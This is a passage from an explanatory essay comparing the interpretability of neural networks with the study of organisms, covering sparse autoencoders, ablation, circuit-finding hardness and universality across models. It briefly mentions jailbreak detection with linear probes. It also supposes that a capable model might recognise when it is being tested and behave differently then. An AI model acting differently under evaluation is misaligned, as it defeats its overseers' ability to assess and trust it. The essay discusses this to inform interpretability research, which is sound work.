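If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the network stores h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃. It recovers feature i by calculating max(0, fᵢ·h), where fᵢ·h means multiplying the matching entries of fᵢ and h and adding the results.

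| Features present | Stored numbers | Recovered strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 only | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The network perfectly recovers a feature that appears alone, because the other two readings are −0.5 and become zero. Two features together come back at half strength, and three cancel out. But if each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.7 per cent of inputs, so the network can store an extra feature with only rare errors.

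A researcher who studied the two numbers separately would find that neither stands for one feature. The first rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, while the second rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3. This problem is much worse in larger networks, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is unclear how much of their toy networks' behaviour carries over to real ones. They also considered three definitions of "feature" without fully committing to any.

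### What sparse autoencoders recover

Researchers can check a sparse autoencoder against the right answer only when they made the features themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes such a test with 128 known features. The autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of them when the number of features active at once was set to 20, but only 23.4 per cent when it was set to 50. Researchers who use this type of autoencoder on a language model also have to set this number, but nobody knows the right value.

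With real models, researchers often replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, did this for GPT-2 small with eight autoencoders of different sizes. On their scale, 0 is the model's performance with the layer's activations set to zero and 1 is its normal performance. The smallest autoencoder, with 768 features, scored 0.915, and the largest, with 98,304, scored 0.980. These high scores are averages over ordinary text, so an autoencoder could score well and still lose a concept that matters for a particular task.

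Leask and colleagues tested whether larger autoencoders converge on one true list of features. They moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one rebuilt activations more accurately. Some features helped, which meant that the smaller autoencoder's list was incomplete. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the autoencoder with 768. Other features made the result worse because they duplicated what was already there.

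The larger lists had a different fault, caused by the penalty on active features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features and represent a blue square with two, "blue" and "square". A larger one has room for all nine combinations and can use a single "blue square" feature. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the two separate features each have an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The combined feature reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

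Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. These parts resembled features that smaller autoencoders had found directly in the network. The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions.

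Changing the size of the autoencoder therefore changes the parts list, and neither list is clearly right. The study covered two fairly small language models and no very large autoencoders, but its reasoning about the penalty applies more widely. Larger groupings of features may be more stable, however. Hu and colleagues cite work in which separately trained autoencoders disagreed about individual features but agreed more about the spaces those features covered together. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size that suits the task.

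Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss two further problems. The first is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for animals might not activate on a sentence about dogs because the "dog" feature already includes that information, so an inactive feature doesn't prove that the concept is absent. The second is that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights have sometimes received interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks, so such scores cannot show that the features reflect anything the network learned.

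### Why Google DeepMind's team moved on

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained in an online post that they had no correct list of features to compare against, so they had tested whether autoencoders helped to detect when a user wanted help with something harmful. This included cases where the user disguised the request with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

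They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations with weights learned from labelled examples. The linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the autoencoder to have an advantage on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a detector based on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

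Further training on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations than on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The model may not represent harmful intent as one basic concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working correctly and still be unhelpful.

The autoencoders helped the team notice accidental differences in the training data, such as prompts that ended in brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could achieve similar results on this kind of problem. Smith and colleagues said that their own result alone would not have been enough to change direction. They were also influenced by other groups' disappointing results from using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or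 steer their behaviour. The team planned instead to compare models with one another, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

Many researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and no single method has replaced them. Smith and colleagues saw promise in Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested sets of features, so the general features have to work without the specific ones. These seemed to reduce both absorption and "blue square" combinations. Transcoders, another variant, predict a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing its activations, though the team doubted they would transform the field either. Simple directions in a model's activations remain strong competitors. On a test of making a language model answer in a chosen language, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for such a direction and 42.3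 for the autoencoder version, although the two methods acted on different layers.

A newer approach looks for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced the Jacobian lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), this tool measures how an activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. It connects an internal state to something people can read, but it targets only part of the model's activity, so even a perfect version would not supply a complete parts list.

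### A new specimen every seven weeks

Biologists today study essentially the same worm whose wiring White and Brenner published in 1986, so forty years of results apply to the same animal. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in 2026 that a new AI model had taken the lead about every seven weeks. At that rate, the leading model will change about seven times while researchers spend a year studying one.

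Some interpretability work has to be redone for each new model. A sparse autoencoder learns the activations of one layer of one model, so a new model generally needs new autoencoders and new explanations of their features. But Smith and colleagues found that when a developer adapts an existing model for conversation, adjusting the old autoencoders with a little conversational data worked about as well as training new ones.

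Researchers don't have to follow the newest model, however. A network does not age or die, and anyone with its weights can keep studying it. Leask and colleagues used GPT-2 small six years after its release, and researchers have studied InceptionV1's curve detectors for even longer. Model turnover is therefore a smaller problem for learning how networks work in general than for checking whether a particular new system is safe. How much it slows those checks depends on whether circuits recur from one model to the next.

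### When other parts make up for the loss

In a 2024 study cited by Hu and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads from language models. Later components partly compensated for the loss, by amounts that varied from input to input.

Suppose head A adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a later head B adds 1, for a total of 4. When a researcher removes A, B compensates by adding 2.5 instead of 1. The score falls by only 1.5, so A appears half as important as it was.

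The songbird experiments erred in the opposite direction, because suddenly silencing a region of the zebra finch's brain made that region look more necessary for song than it was. Birds with permanent damage to the region recovered, which showed that they could sing without it. Birds need time to recover, but a network can compensate within a single run, without any change to its weights. Even the most sudden ablation may therefore make part of a network look less important than it is.

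However, researchers can prevent the compensation in a neural network. In the example, they could remove A and hold B's contribution at its usual value of 1. The score would then fall from 4 to 1, which shows A's full contribution of 3. Nobody can hold every downstream neuron in a bird's brain at its normal activity. Even in a network, though, researchers have to know which parts to hold, and because compensation varies between inputs, a result from one input may not apply to another.

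Interventions can also create effects that don't normally occur. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024). In a simplified version, a layer holds two numbers. The first tracks a concept but doesn't affect the output, and the second affects the output but is normally zero. For two inputs that differ in the concept, the layer holds (−1, 0) and (1, 0).

A researcher suspects that the diagonal direction (1, 1) stores the concept and copies the second input's value along that direction into the first. This adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0), giving (0, 1). The second number, which was zero for both original inputs, is now active, and the output changes. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses the diagonal direction to represent the concept. Checking whether each altered value ever occurs naturally would expose this mistake, and that check is much easier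 in networks than in brains.

### How hard it can be to find a circuit

Even with a perfect parts list, researchers would have to work out which parts produce a behaviour. A network with 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, asked whether any cleverer method could avoid such a search. They studied two versions of the problem. The first is to determine whether some circuit of at most u neurons gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. The second requires the circuit to match the network on every possible input.

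Both problems are NP-hard. If the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The proof turns a known hard problem into a circuit-finding problem. The known problem is to decide, from a list of who knows whom, whether some group of k people all know one another.

Adolfi and colleagues represent a set of people as a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The network contains a sufficient circuit of k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons exactly when some k of the people all know one another. For 10 people and 20 pairs who know each other, the network has 32 neurons, and a group of three who all know one another corresponds to a circuit of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. A fast method for finding circuits in every network would therefore find these groups quickly,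 which mathematicians believe is impossible in general.

Adolfi and colleagues also showed that the search remains hard when limited to small circuits, and that in general even approximate answers are infeasible. This is a serious objection to the idea that full access must make circuits easy to find. But it does not show that networks are harder to study than organisms, because a biologist with a brain's complete wiring would face the same kind of search.

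We also can't infer much about typical cases from a worst-case result. People regularly find good delivery routes, although finding the best route is NP-hard in general. The hard networks in the proof encode puzzles about groups of acquaintances, and nobody has shown that training on text or images produces networks like them.

Researchers also usually aim for less than Adolfi and colleagues' definition requires. The 26 attention heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small reproduced most of one behaviour on a chosen type of sentence. They did not have to prove that 25 heads would be too few, or that the circuit worked on all possible text. These easier goals give a weaker guarantee, because a circuit that matches the network on the tested sentences may fail on others.

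### Unfamiliar concepts and recognised tests

A network may represent things people have no concept for. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which might use some property of chemical structure that biologists would not at first understand. Even if an autoencoder isolated that feature perfectly, a researcher could look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and see no pattern. Biologists also find unfamiliar mechanisms in organisms, but a network trained on far more data than a person could read may contain more of them.

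People can eventually understand a neural network's unfamiliar methods, but it may take years. The method networks use for modular multiplication looked obscure for more than three years, even though people already had the right mathematics. The delay could be much longer if they first had to invent the concept.

A model would also be harder to study if it could tell that someone was testing it. The researcher might then explain how it behaves in tests but learn little about how it behaves in use. Animals can also behave unnaturally in a laboratory, as the immobilised worms show, but a capable language model might infer from the wording of a prompt what the experimenter hopes to find, which a worm cannot do.

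Access to the weights may offer an answer, because the same weights operate during the test and afterwards. Researchers could try the experiment Jenner imagined and change the computation that detects a test. They would first have to find that computation, then rule out other ways the model might detect a test.

### The case against working from the bottom up

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think these difficulties reflect a mistaken approach. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part explains. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

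Part of Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only a short explanation in mind. Reducing a terabyte to a kilobyte means shrinking it a billionfold. They reason that if such a short description captured what the model does, developers could probably replace the model with something much simpler. A summary that left out unusual cases would be easier to understand, but those cases are often the dangerous ones.

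Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, describing the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network, hardly changed in one study when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. Neurons in the language model BERT seemed to have clear meanings until researchers tried a different collection of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled one task, and those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

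They prefer to work from the top down. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. DeepMind's linear probe supports this preference, since it detected harmful intent without anyone explaining the circuit behind it.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) disputes the claim that complex networks cannot be explained. Potts argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. But people designed the training process, not the mechanisms it produced, so building a network helps us understand it less than designing a radio helps us understand the radio.

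The argument about length is strongest when the goal is to explain everything a model does. An explanation of one behaviour in a language model can be short, just as Jacob and Monod explained the lac operon without explaining the rest of the bacterium. The claim about the record is also too strong. The accounts of curve detectors and modular addition have held up, and Potts lists cases in which studying networks' internals led to better designs. One such case is the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue repeated patterns.

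In biology, too, both top-down and bottom-up work have been useful. Barlow and Levick found the retina's main algorithm from the responses of whole ganglion cells, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott would recommend, but biologists had to examine the parts to learn which cells carry out the algorithm.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit to fix it. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on behavioural tests in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become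 more adversarial.

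## Do findings carry over between networks as they do between species?

A new leading model appears about every seven weeks, so the effort interpretability takes depends heavily on how much of what researchers learn from one network holds for the next. Biologists have the same problem with species, and evolutionary conservation often solves it. Yeast, worms, flies and humans have common ancestors, so a mechanism that biologists explain in one often works much the same way in the others.

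### What common descent gives biologists

Biologists found several of the main genes for programmed cell death, the process Lazebnik studied, in the worm *C. elegans*. As a hermaphrodite develops, 131 of its 1,090 non-reproductive cells die, the same ones in every worm. In 1986 Hilary Ellis and Robert Horvitz reported that these cells survive if either of two genes, *ced-3* and *ced-4*, is broken. Horvitz's group later found a third gene, *ced-9*, that protects cells from dying.

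Biologists connected these genes to human disease by comparing sequences. The gene *ced-9* resembles *BCL2*, a human gene already known from lymphomas, and *ced-3* resembles the gene for a human enzyme that cuts proteins. When David Vaux and colleagues put human *BCL2* into worms in 1992, some cells that normally die survived. Biologists identified a human counterpart of *ced-4* in 1997.

Hox genes, which help determine what each region of an embryo becomes, are a second example. Mutations in a fly's Hox genes can put a body part in the wrong place, such as a leg where an antenna should be. In the early 1980s researchers noticed that several of these genes share a stretch of about 180 bases, the homeobox. They used it to search other animals' DNA and soon found similar genes in frogs, mice and humans. In 1990 William McGinnis's group activated a mouse Hox gene throughout fly larvae, and the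 flies grew legs in place of antennae.

By common estimates, about 60 per cent of human genes have a recognisable counterpart in the fruit fly and about half have one in the worm, though the figures depend on how close a match researchers require. More than a third of yeast's genes have human counterparts. In 2015 Aashiq Kachroo and colleagues replaced 414 essential yeast genes, one at a time, with the human versions, and the yeast survived in nearly half the cases.

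A gene and its counterpart in another species can do the same molecular job but affect the organism differently. The gene *BRCA1* helps repair broken DNA in both humans and worms. Inherited faults in it raise a woman's risk of breast cancer, whereas worms without it have more male offspring than usual because their chromosomes sometimes fail to separate properly.

Other genes have kept much of their sequence but changed function. The gene *fushi tarazu* lies among the fly's Hox genes and has a homeobox, but it helps divide the embryo into segments instead of determining what a segment becomes. Even in cell death, the proteins interact differently in worms and humans. The worm's CED-9 protein blocks CED-4 by binding to it. Human BCL-2 mainly stops mitochondria from releasing a protein that activates the human counterpart of CED-4.

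### Similarity without descent

*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, which is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". Separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so any resemblance must have another cause, which could be similar training data, similar designs, or a task with only a few good solutions.

Biologists call the corresponding process in nature convergent evolution. Octopuses and humans evolved camera-like eyes separately. Both have a lens and a retina, but the nerve fibres run in front of the light receptors in a human eye and behind them in an octopus's. Someone who understood the optics of one eye would understand much of the other, but would be wrong to assume that its wiring was the same.

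Some models do have something like descent. When a developer fine-tunes a model by training it further on new data, the new version starts with all the old weights. Researchers can therefore look for a circuit in its old place first, and Smith and colleagues could adapt old autoencoders with little compute. In distillation, a new network learns to imitate another's outputs. It acquires some of the other network's behaviour, but there is no reason to expect the same parts in the same places unless it also starts from a copy of the weights.

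The early evidence for universality came from image networks, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in the early layers of many such networks, along with neurons that respond where a finely textured area meets a smooth one. The circuits behind these features were also analogous across networks. But detecting curves and changes of texture is useful for almost any task involving photographs, so these features are among the most likely to recur.

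### How many neurons recur

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four things networks can share: a behaviour, an algorithm, the information they represent, and individual parts that do the same job. The paper tests for shared parts by comparing neurons across five versions of GPT-2 that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. Neurons that don't recur under these conditions are unlikely to recur in models from different companies.

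The team ran all five models on 100 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in the others. With so many candidates, the best match will look fairly good by chance. The team therefore subtracted the best match with random mixtures of neurons:

excess = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture).

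The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. Only 1.3 per cent of the neurons in the medium-sized model passed (1,253 of 98,304), compared with about 4 per cent in the small one. Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. For example, one fires when the previous token contains a comma, another fires in medical text, and a third makes the model less likely to predict a year.

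Networks could learn the same features and still produce these low figures. The toy network, for example, stores three features in two numbers, with the features' directions spaced evenly around a circle. A second network might store the same features in the same arrangement, but turned by 45 degrees. If the features appear one at a time and equally often, each number in the first network correlates at only about 0.71 with its best match in the second. With thousands of neurons, a random rotation would leave almost no neuron with a close match, even though both networks would represent the same things.

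The few neurons that do recur seem to be important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that they appear early in training and mostly persist, and that silencing them changes the models' predictions. Silencing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little. This result is surprising if the others are the great majority, as they were in Gurnee and colleagues' count, so it is worth checking with other kinds of ablation.

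### One family of algorithms, different members

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda looked for universality in algorithms instead of neurons. They trained small networks to combine elements of a group, which is a set of operations where doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Modular addition is one example. Another is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

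They proposed that the networks turn each element into a matrix, ρ, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = tr(ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c)⁻¹),

where tr means the sum of the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is correct, because the three matrices then cancel out. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the formula Nanda and colleagues had found.

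Each group has several suitable sets of matrices. The simplest useful set for rearrangements gives each one a single number, −1 if it takes an odd number of swaps and 1 if it takes an even number. Two odd rearrangements combine to make an even one, since (−1) × (−1) = 1. Knowing whether the answer is odd or even rules out 60 of the 120 possibilities, so the network needs at least one more set to find the right one. In the network the team studied most closely, this set and a set of 4 × 4 matrices together explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores.

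Chughtai and colleagues examined networks of two designs on seven groups, with four random starts each, and trained 50 networks on the rearrangements of five objects. All the networks seemed to use the same general method, but they differed in which sets of matrices they learned, how many, and in what order. The researchers called this evidence for "weak" universality, in which networks share principles, and against "strong" universality, in which they share particular features and circuits.

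*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) soon disputed even the weak version. It repeated the experiment for rearrangements of five and six objects, and instead explained the networks' answers in terms of cosets, which are subsets such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that put the first object in third place. The two teams had full access to the same kind of small network and still described it differently, so a claim that networks share an algorithm can fail because the description of the algorithm was wrong.

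*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that networks can do modular addition by two different methods. The "clock" method, which Nanda and colleagues described, adds two angles. The "pizza" method places both numbers on a circle and averages the two points. On a twelve-hour clock, 3 and 5 average towards 4 o'clock, 9 and 11 towards 10 o'clock, and 1 and 7 to the centre, although all three pairs add up to 8. The network therefore has to treat opposite directions as the same answer and use other frequencies when the average falls at the centre. Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one method to the other.

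*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both methods carry out a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you find a number by intersecting sets. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder puts it in the set 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second puts it in the set 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both sets, so the number is 10. In the networks, each neuron responds to a set of answers that are close together in a certain sense, and the output combines many such sets.

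This theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions on the clock, and measurements on several network designs fitted that prediction well. This makes the theory more than a relabelling, which it could easily have been, because any two networks that give the same answers share an algorithm if we describe it vaguely enough. But a researcher could not tell from the abstract version whether a particular network averages points or adds angles.

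### The same steps, carried out by different heads

In language models, too, the steps of a computation seem more stable than the parts that carry them out. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved 154 versions of each model while training it on 300 billion tokens.

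One task was completing the sentence about Mary and John. At the end of training, some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this information to steer a final group of heads away from "John" and towards "Mary", which the final group copies to the output.

In a model with 160 million parameters, one head began copying after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and the model could still do the task. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step mattered at different points in training and found that the importance of each stayed fairly steady, generally above 50 per cent on their scale and above 70 per cent for the last step.

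The larger models used much the same steps. Unlike them, the 160-million-parameter model had no heads specialised in detecting duplicate words. In all the models, the copying heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training.

The result across training is closer to conservation than to universality, since each saved version inherits its weights from the one before. The result across sizes is better evidence of universality, but all the Pythia models have similar designs and learned from the same text. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms.

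### Features that shift within a stable space

Some of the apparent differences between networks may come from researchers' tools. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of one GPT-2 model, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. They counted two features as a match if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other.

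About 52 per cent of the 16,384 features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 per cent reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer. These unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

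Taken together, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace, a limited set of directions, in every autoencoder, so they were not simply noise. Each autoencoder may have picked different directions to describe the same subspace, just as you can describe positions on a flat map with axes pointing north and east or north-east and south-east. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature they learned in the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing in another autoencoder.

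If two autoencoders produce different features from the same network, a researcher who compares features across two networks will find mismatches even where the networks are alike. Comparing subspaces should avoid some of these false mismatches, though a subspace is harder to interpret than a feature that responds to one recognisable thing.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the broader claim that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. It applies even to networks trained on different kinds of data, so an image network and a language model should increasingly represent the same things as similar.

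Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity favour large networks. Wider networks get higher scores by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. The team therefore shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, and calculated a threshold τ that scores for unrelated representations would rarely exceed. If the raw score for the correctly matched data is s, the corrected score is

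max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

A raw score of 0.6 looks impressive, but if the threshold is 0.5, the corrected score is only 0.2.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. One measure compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. About 1 per cent would match by chance. This measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85.

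Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks' representations increasingly match in which things are close neighbours, but not in how far apart things are. They think this refines the hypothesis rather than refuting it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for some convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what representations converge to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

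It is encouraging for interpretability when two networks represent the same concepts as neighbours, but this doesn't show that they compute in the same way. Both could place wolves near dogs using different circuits. The clock and pizza networks, for example, start from the same circular arrangement of numbers but combine the numbers differently.

### What it costs to study the next model

A biologist who finds a new gene can search a database for similar sequences in other species within minutes. Researchers have no equivalent for neural networks. A neuron's position doesn't help them find its counterpart in a separately trained network, so they have to run both networks on the same inputs and look for matches. The worm's neurons keep their identity from one individual to the next, but the parts of a neural network do so only in exact copies and, to some extent, in fine-tuned versions.

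Researchers can reuse an account of an algorithm when they study other models, because it tells them what to look for. Suppose, for illustration, that working out how one model does a task takes twelve months, and finding and testing the same algorithm in another takes one month. Studying seven models would then take 12 + 6 × 1 = 18 months, compared with 7 × 12 = 84 if every model required a fresh start. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that, if circuits are largely universal, researchers might compile a "periodic table" of them and consult it automatically. If circuits differ in every model, they see less reason to spend much labour on the details of one model and more reason to build automated methods.

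Automation already helps researchers find the same parts in a new model. Tigges and colleagues used a method that scores every connection in a fixed number of passes through the model, whatever its size, but they left the two largest Pythia models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, out of the circuit search because it would have taken too much computing power. Researchers also have to test each match, since a new model may do the same task by a different method, such as the pizza method instead of the clock method.

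Past findings save the least time on abilities that earlier models lacked, because researchers have no known circuit to look for. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do, which let them compare circuits across model sizes.

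## Are trained networks as opaque as evolved organisms?

Separately trained networks often carry out the same steps with different parts, so researchers have to find the parts again in each new model. The difficulty depends partly on how tidily training arranges them. Like the insides of these networks, the insides of worms and bacteria were not designed by anyone, yet biologists have found clear order in some of them. Comparing evolution with training helps explain where such order comes from and whether developers could produce more of it in networks.

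### Mutation and gradient descent

Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, and those that help it leave more offspring tend to spread. *Evolution and Tinkering*, a 1977 essay by François Jacob, who had worked on the lac operon, compared this process to the work of a tinkerer. An engineer plans a machine and orders the right materials, whereas a tinkerer makes something useful from whatever is at hand. In one of Jacob's examples, the lungs of land animals began as a piece of a fish's gullet.

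Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program adjusts every weight w at once, according to its effect on the error L:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is again the step size.

Gradient descent can spread one job over many parts. Suppose a network's output is w₁ + w₂, the right answer is 1, and both weights start at 0. Raising either weight reduces the error equally, so gradient descent raises them together until each is 0.5. A mutation that set one weight to 1 and left the other at 0 would work just as well, and the result would be easier to interpret because only one weight would contribute to the output.

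Evolution's tinkering makes organisms harder to understand in some ways and easier in others. A reused part may keep its old job alongside the new one, which makes it hard to label. But reuse also leaves related parts in many species, so biologists can compare them.

Organisms also face limits that ordinary networks don't. An animal has to supply its neurons with energy and fit their wiring into its body. The human genome is far too small to list every synapse in a brain, so development has to reuse the same instructions many times. Ordinary training sets a separate value for nearly every weight and penalizes the use of another connection little or not at all. The limits on organisms should make them more compact and repetitive than networks, and therefore easier to understand.

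Neither evolution nor training favours readability for its own sake, so any readability must be a by-product of something else. If two animals leave equally many offspring, or two networks make equally few errors, neither process favours the one that is easier to understand.

### Why some evolved systems have clear parts

In his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems evolve faster if they consist of stable units. He imagined two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts each. Each time they add a part, there is a 1 per cent chance that an interruption makes the unfinished assembly fall apart. A watchmaker who assembles all 1,000 parts in one go succeeds in only about 4 of every 100,000 attempts. One who first builds stable units of ten parts completes each unit about 90 per cent of the time, and an interruption undoes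 only the assembly he is working on.

Simon called the resulting systems "nearly decomposable", meaning that parts interact strongly within a unit and weakly between units. A researcher can then study each unit almost separately. Simon also thought the evidence might be biased, because people might not understand complex systems without this structure at all.

In 2002 Uri Alon and his colleagues reported that certain small wiring patterns, which they called network motifs, occur much more often in biological networks than chance would predict. In one motif, the feed-forward loop, gene X controls gene Y, and both control gene Z. The known network of gene control in *E. coli* contained 40 of these loops, compared with about seven in randomised versions. If Z turns on only when both X and Y are active, a brief signal won't activate it, because X switches off before Y has built up. A biologist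 who recognises the loop can therefore make a good first guess at what it does, though its behaviour also depends on whether each connection activates or represses its target.

Simulations suggest two conditions that produce modules. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved circuits of simple logic gates that had to compare two pairs of inputs and combine the results. With a fixed goal, the evolved circuits worked but were tangled. The researchers then switched the goal every 20 generations between detecting that the inputs differed in both pairs and detecting that they differed in at least one. The circuits now evolved a separate module for each pair, so a small change to the final step was enough to meet the new goal.

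Modules can also evolve under a fixed goal if selection penalises connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved small networks to recognise patterns on the two halves of an artificial retina. Selection for performance alone produced tangled networks. When the researchers also penalised connections, the networks became much more modular and performed no worse. Both studies used small problems that divide naturally into parts, so they show that these conditions can produce modules, but not how much such conditions contributed to the modules in living things.

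### Energy limits and single neurons

In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that similar limits make single neurons interpretable. Firing uses energy, and a neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero. Suppose two neurons have to represent two independent quantities, s and t, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each neuron could represent one quantity or a mixture of both.

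| Arrangement | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Average energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | s + 1 | t + 1 | 2.67 |
| Mixed | (s + t)/√2 + √2 | (s − t)/√2 + √2 | 4.67 |

Energy here means the sum of the two squared firing rates. The added constants, 1 and √2, are the smallest that keep the rates from becoming negative. They make the mixed arrangement use 75 per cent more energy than the readable one. Without them, both would use 0.67, so saving energy would be no reason to prefer the readable one.

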